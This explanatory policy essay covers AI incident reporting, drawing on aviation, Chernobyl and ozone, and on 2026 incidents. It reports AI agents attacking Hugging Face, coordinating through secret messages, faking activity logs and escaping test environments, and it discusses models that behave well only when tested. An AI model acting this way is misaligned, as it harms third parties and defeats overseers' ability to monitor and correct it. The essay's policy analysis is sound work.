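Amodei describes a quieter way for staff to influence companies. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Competition for researchers would then encourage caution, even while competition for customers discourages it. This is a plausible explanation of how embedded evaluators spread, but Amodei bases it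 on experience and gives no figures.

Some of the autumn's changes appeared outside the formal policies. Anthropic's October 19 roadmap includes a framework on the pace of AI development, due by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anthropic distinguishes the roadmap's goals from firm commitments, so the framework itself will be a better measure of how much changed.

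### The dispute over warning shots

Many people who worry about catastrophic risk have hoped for a "warning shot", a frightening but limited AI event that would prompt serious precautions before anything worse happened. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the head of one AI company told him that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl might be the best realistic outcome, because governments would not regulate AI without one.

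Nuclear safety is the best historical case for this hope. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986. Five months later, countries adopted two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents quickly and one on helping each other after them. Soviet engineers modified the other reactors of the same design. In 1989, operators worldwide founded an association to inspect one another's plants. These precautions have remained in place since the Soviet Union dissolved.

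Ozone depletion is an even more encouraging case, because the warning came from measurements rather than a disaster. In May 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning sharply each spring. In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals responsible, and they later agreed to phase them out almost entirely. The scientists' report was only part of the reason. Countries had signed a general convention on ozone two months before it appeared. A few large manufacturers also made most of the chemicals, and the biggest, DuPont, supported limits once it expected to be able to sell substitutes.

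Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022) that AI incidents would probably not improve government policy much. He pointed to COVID-19, which killed millions of people and gave governments strong reason to prevent another pandemic. Yet they did not even ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Soares expected governments to handle AI no better because it is newer and harder to understand.

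Events since 2022 have weakened this example but not overturned it. In May 2025, Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. That same month, more than five years after the pandemic began, the members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement, but the United States stayed out, and governments left the rules on sharing viruses and vaccines for later talks. Vaccines arrived in under a year, which suggests that governments are much better at fighting a disaster than at preventing the next one.

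Differences among the three cases help to predict what an AI incident would do. Experts agreed on which chemicals threatened the ozone layer, and they agreed on the cause of the Chernobyl explosion well enough to repair the other reactors, but they still dispute how COVID-19 began. Refrigerator makers could switch to another chemical, but AI companies have nothing that would satisfy their customers and investors in place of more capable models. One helpful similarity to the ozone case is that only a few companies build the most advanced AI models.

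Buck Shlegeris, who works on controlling untrustworthy AI, doubted that even a company that caught its own AI trying to escape would slow down or stop deploying it (*Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*, 2024). Colleagues could call the attempt a fluke or an artifact of the test, and managers would know that their competitors were not stopping. The company might patch the particular behavior and carry on.

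OpenAI's pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic version of this view. The company slowed down after its models attacked another business, even though investors wanted it to speed up. But it stopped only part of its training, and competitors carried on. The response was closer to Uber's temporary halt after the Tempe crash than to the Montreal Protocol. Further action may follow, since the United States and China agreed that September to share information on AI dangers.

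Two further problems could make warning shots less useful for AI than for reactors. If unauthorized actions by agents become common, people will pay less attention to them. The most dangerous model may also give no warning, because a model that can recognize a test could behave well until it caused a failure too large to contain. Others expect many smaller failures first, because AI companies release weaker models before stronger ones, and the weaker models should make clumsier attempts that people can catch.

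Small warnings help only if someone acts on them. In 1983, three years before the Chernobyl accident, tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power instead of reducing it. The designers informed other plants and planned modifications, but they had not modified the Chernobyl reactor when its operators pressed the emergency shutdown button.

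## Can incident reporting replace publicity as a source of learning?

After engineers found the control-rod fault at Ignalina, no outside body made sure that anyone fixed it. Commercial aviation has had a system for getting known faults fixed since the 1970s, and many proposals for AI incident reporting borrow from it. Under these proposals, companies and their staff would report failures and near misses to a public body, so fixes would not depend on news coverage.

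### From a near miss to a rule for every airline

In the fall of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but it had no regular way to warn other airlines. About six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach. Their plane hit the mountain, and all 92 people aboard died.

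The National Transportation Safety Board investigated. It can demand records and testimony, but it does not regulate airlines, and people who sue for damages cannot use its conclusions as evidence. The board found that pilots and controllers understood the same instruction differently. When the controller cleared the flight for the approach, the crew thought they could descend to 1,800 feet at once, although that altitude was safe only closer to the airport.

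The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does regulate airlines, then changed the procedure for all of them. Pilots on such an approach now stay at the last altitude a controller assigned until they reach a part of the route with a published altitude. The FAA can reject the board's recommendations, but federal law requires it to respond formally within 90 days. The board publicly records whether it finds the response acceptable.

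The FAA also created the Aviation Safety Reporting System for crews like United's. NASA, which has no power over airlines, runs the system and removes names from reports. With some exceptions, the FAA cannot use a report to punish anyone. Wei and Heim (2026) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that the system has received more than two million reports, and credit much of its success to these protections.

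Most incidents that a reporting system collects never become news, so an industry that learns only from disasters ignores most of its evidence. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm.

### Where an AI incident drops out

Outsiders have examined the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 more closely than any other AI incident, but most of these steps still did not happen.

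| Step | Aviation | Hugging Face attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff report early signs to an outside body | Crews report to NASA | OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, but the public learned of it only after the attack |
| Independent investigators find the cause | The safety board, with legal powers | Two research groups, on terms they agreed with OpenAI |
| Investigators publish causes and recommendations | Yes, including the company's failings | They published what the agents did, but did not examine OpenAI's safeguards |
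| A regulator changes the rule for everyone | The FAA | Not so far; OpenAI changed its own monitoring |
| Someone tracks the recommendations | The safety board | Nobody has this duty |

The first missing step may have mattered most. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Anthropic and Meta later described cases in which their systems had also broken into other organizations' systems. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May. That spring OpenAI, roughly like United, had a warning that other companies could have used.

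METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the attack. According to Mission Local, they found that about 1,200 agents had found a message board where agents left each other secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. But the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. The safety board faced no such limit after the Uber crash in Tempe, and it criticized Uber's safety culture as well as its software.

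### What AI companies have to report

By late 2026, several laws required AI companies to report some incidents to a government. The table compares four sets of rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but it explains how companies can meet a binding duty in the EU's AI Act.

| Rules | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who sees it | In force? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
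| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | Deaths; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious cybersecurity breaches; disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | The underlying duty has applied since August 2025, and the EU gained power to enforce it in August 2026 |
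| AI Act, serious-incident rules | Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Similar harms, including violations of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread harms | National regulators | Originally due in August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone most high-risk rules to December 2027 or later |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power | Physical harm from a stolen or uncontrolled model; catastrophic harm; some kinds of deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The governor's emergency services office, or police and safety agencies in an emergency | Since January 2026 |
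| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of similarly large models | The same list as in California | 72 hours | A state office | From January 2027 |

The European code requires much more detail than California's law. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, a report under the code must cover details including the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective steps. Companies must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the contents of a California report as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a short, plain statement of what happened. The European version is closer to an aviation report, except that the company investigates itself.

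#### Why the Hugging Face attack did not count

California's law had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the emergency services office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why it was at least doubtful that the incident had to be reported. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

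When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The finding about faked activity logs came in late August, after the hearing. It strengthens the case for deception, although the catastrophe condition would still be hard to meet. Incident reports are supposed to help the government find such things out, but this law requires a report only once the answers are known.

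Most of the incidents that changed company rules would not have triggered the law either. The sycophantic GPT-4o and Grok's sexualized images fit none of the four categories. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people, but the law's definition of catastrophic harm requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The European code could cover more of these cases because it includes individual deaths and rights violations. It also includes serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day reporting deadline. This brings it closer to covering the Hugging Face attack, though one of the models involved was not yet on the market.

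#### How many reports have arrived?

Neither California nor the EU appears to have published a count of incident reports. California's emergency services office must begin publishing annual anonymized summaries by January 1, 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. At an August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

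In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, but OpenAI told the institute that it had internal response plans and cited its withdrawal of the GPT-4o update as an example. Chinese companies have had to report illegal AI-generated content to the authorities since 2023, though this requirement serves censorship at least as much as safety.

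### Mandatory, voluntary or both?

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes the strictest scheme. Before releasing a model, a company would write down its argument that the model does not threaten national security. An incident would be anything that weakens a claim in that argument. For example, if the company had claimed that its model could not help an amateur find serious software flaws, evidence that the model had helped an amateur do so would be an incident even if nobody was harmed. The company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then investigate the cause and order every relevant company to make the same fix.

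Ortega's proposed reporting duty would supply most of the steps missing from the Hugging Face case, and it handles near misses better than California's list of harms. But it covers only models already released to the public, so an incident during internal testing might fall outside it. Arnold and Llerena want more emphasis on internal use, because companies often use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

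Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining mandatory and voluntary reporting, because a mandatory scheme receives only what the law defines and a voluntary one depends on what people choose to send. Companies would have to report certain incidents, their staff and other organizations could report more, and members of the public would have their own channel. An independent board would investigate the most significant cases. Dixon and Frase point to American health care, where relying on voluntary reports left out many incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

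Wei and Heim doubt that one system can both help an industry learn and hold companies accountable. Engineers are unlikely to describe their own mistakes to an agency that can fine their employer. Aviation separates the two functions. The FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programs for different groups of workers, in addition to its mandatory rules.

Some evidence suggests that mandatory reports change behavior. Wei and Heim cite research on American data breaches, which found that identity-theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to notify the state attorney general. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts in which the hackers had also taken the encryption key. Data-breach complaints fell by 13.1% in the states that closed this loophole. The wording of the reporting trigger can evidently matter as much as the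 duty to report, which is a problem for California's fourth category.

#### Safety or rights?

Proposals also differ on which harms to include. Ortega would cover only extreme threats to national security, while the AI Act includes violations of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination. Wei and Heim found that most reporting systems in other industries don't cover rights violations, probably because people rather than machines used to commit them.

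A narrow reporting system is easier to run and less likely to be overwhelmed by complaints. But rights violations such as biased credit scoring seldom produce a focusing event, so reports of them could add the most. The company may not notice the violation, and the person it rejected cannot see how the model treated anyone else. A system that requires companies to report would therefore also need a way for outsiders to report, and probably audits.

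### Candor or pressure?

People report candidly to NASA's system because it keeps their names secret and offers them some protection from punishment. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. AI companies also risk lawsuits, so they have the same reason not to report incidents.

However, secrecy removes the pressure that made companies act in many of the cases above. If the complaint about Zoom's virtual backgrounds had gone into a confidential database instead of going viral, Zoom might have ignored it for longer.

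Confidential reporting can lead to more fixes than public reporting if companies report many more incidents, even if they fix a smaller share of them. Suppose a company has 100 near misses a year. If every report becomes public, it reports only 10 but fixes the causes of 8, because people are watching. If reports stay confidential, it reports 60 and has to fix the causes of only 9 to do better than under the public system. Whether it fixes that many depends on who reads the reports and what they can make the company do. Nobody has measured these reporting and fix rates for AI companies.

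A regulator can replace some of the missing public pressure if it has the power and the staff. California's reports go to an emergency services office and are exempt from the state's public records law. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation of the law's transparency rules, but a company could report a dangerous fault on time and then leave it in place. Arnold and Llerena warn that reports are of little use if they stay in an agency with limited authority.

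Confidentiality may also be harder to provide in AI than in aviation. NASA can describe a near miss without revealing which of many thousands of pilots reported it. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a description detailed enough to teach competitors something might identify the company that reported it.

Other industries can't simply copy NASA's system either. American railroads tried, again with NASA running the program, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim think AI developers might be just as reluctant, because they compete fiercely and already withhold technical details. Some of aviation's programs also depend on labor unions, which are rare at AI companies.

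### Reporting and publicity need each other

Aviation uses both confidentiality and publicity, keeping near misses confidential but investigating crashes in public. A crash led to the confidential system itself, after United's earlier near miss had not been enough to prompt it.

AI policy has followed a similar course. Publicity around the Hugging Face attack drew attention to the gap in California's law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI, which had opposed an earlier, stricter California bill, asked the state in August to toughen SB 53. On November 18, a state report recommended expanding incident reporting, requiring independent testing, and letting the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)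 links these proposals, which are not yet law, to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, after eight members of Congress called the bill's concerns "hypothetical". Wiener has an interest in defending his bill, but it would also have required annual audits by outside auditors, who could have examined OpenAI's safeguards without the company's permission.

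Publicity also encouraged companies to disclose more. Anthropic and Meta came forward within days of OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI later disclosed six more cases, which CBS News covered in *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. The disclosures clustered, as car recalls do. A company that had found a problem when there was less publicity might have kept it to itself, so a regular duty to report is still worth having.

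Publicity also needs to be supplemented by incident reporting because journalists usually start with a victim or a leak. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) gives the example of social media, where companies had no duty to monitor or report harms systematically and policymakers learned of many risks only once there was a crisis. Incident reports could show which faults are recurring before a crisis occurs, and they would give lawmakers evidence beyond the latest scandal.

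### When reporting becomes paperwork

Skeptics worry that companies will file reports without learning from them. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, participants at a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts in London warned that a purely mandatory system could produce low-quality reports that companies file only to comply. They also warned that purely voluntary systems miss serious harms, and suggested requiring reports of severe incidents while offering a voluntary channel for near misses.

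Experience in other industries gives the skeptics some support. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that gave the federal safety regulator confusing answers and denied that defects existed. One later recalled its cars for the faults it had denied. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another. Companies that expect a lawsuit may also write less down, so a duty to report can leave investigators with fewer records.

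A longer form would not solve these problems. The United crew's near miss could have been described on one page, but the report was useful only if somebody compared it with others and warned other airlines. Two proposals rely more on follow-up than on the initial report. Wei and Heim suggest a short first notice followed by details as the company learns more, which the European code already requires. Arnold and Llerena would let companies report less urgent events periodically and give officials the power to investigate when a report raises questions.

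California's first annual summary will be an early test of incident reporting. In 2026, three companies' models broke into other organizations' systems. If the summary lists no incidents for that year, that will be better evidence that the law's reporting threshold is high than that AI is safe.
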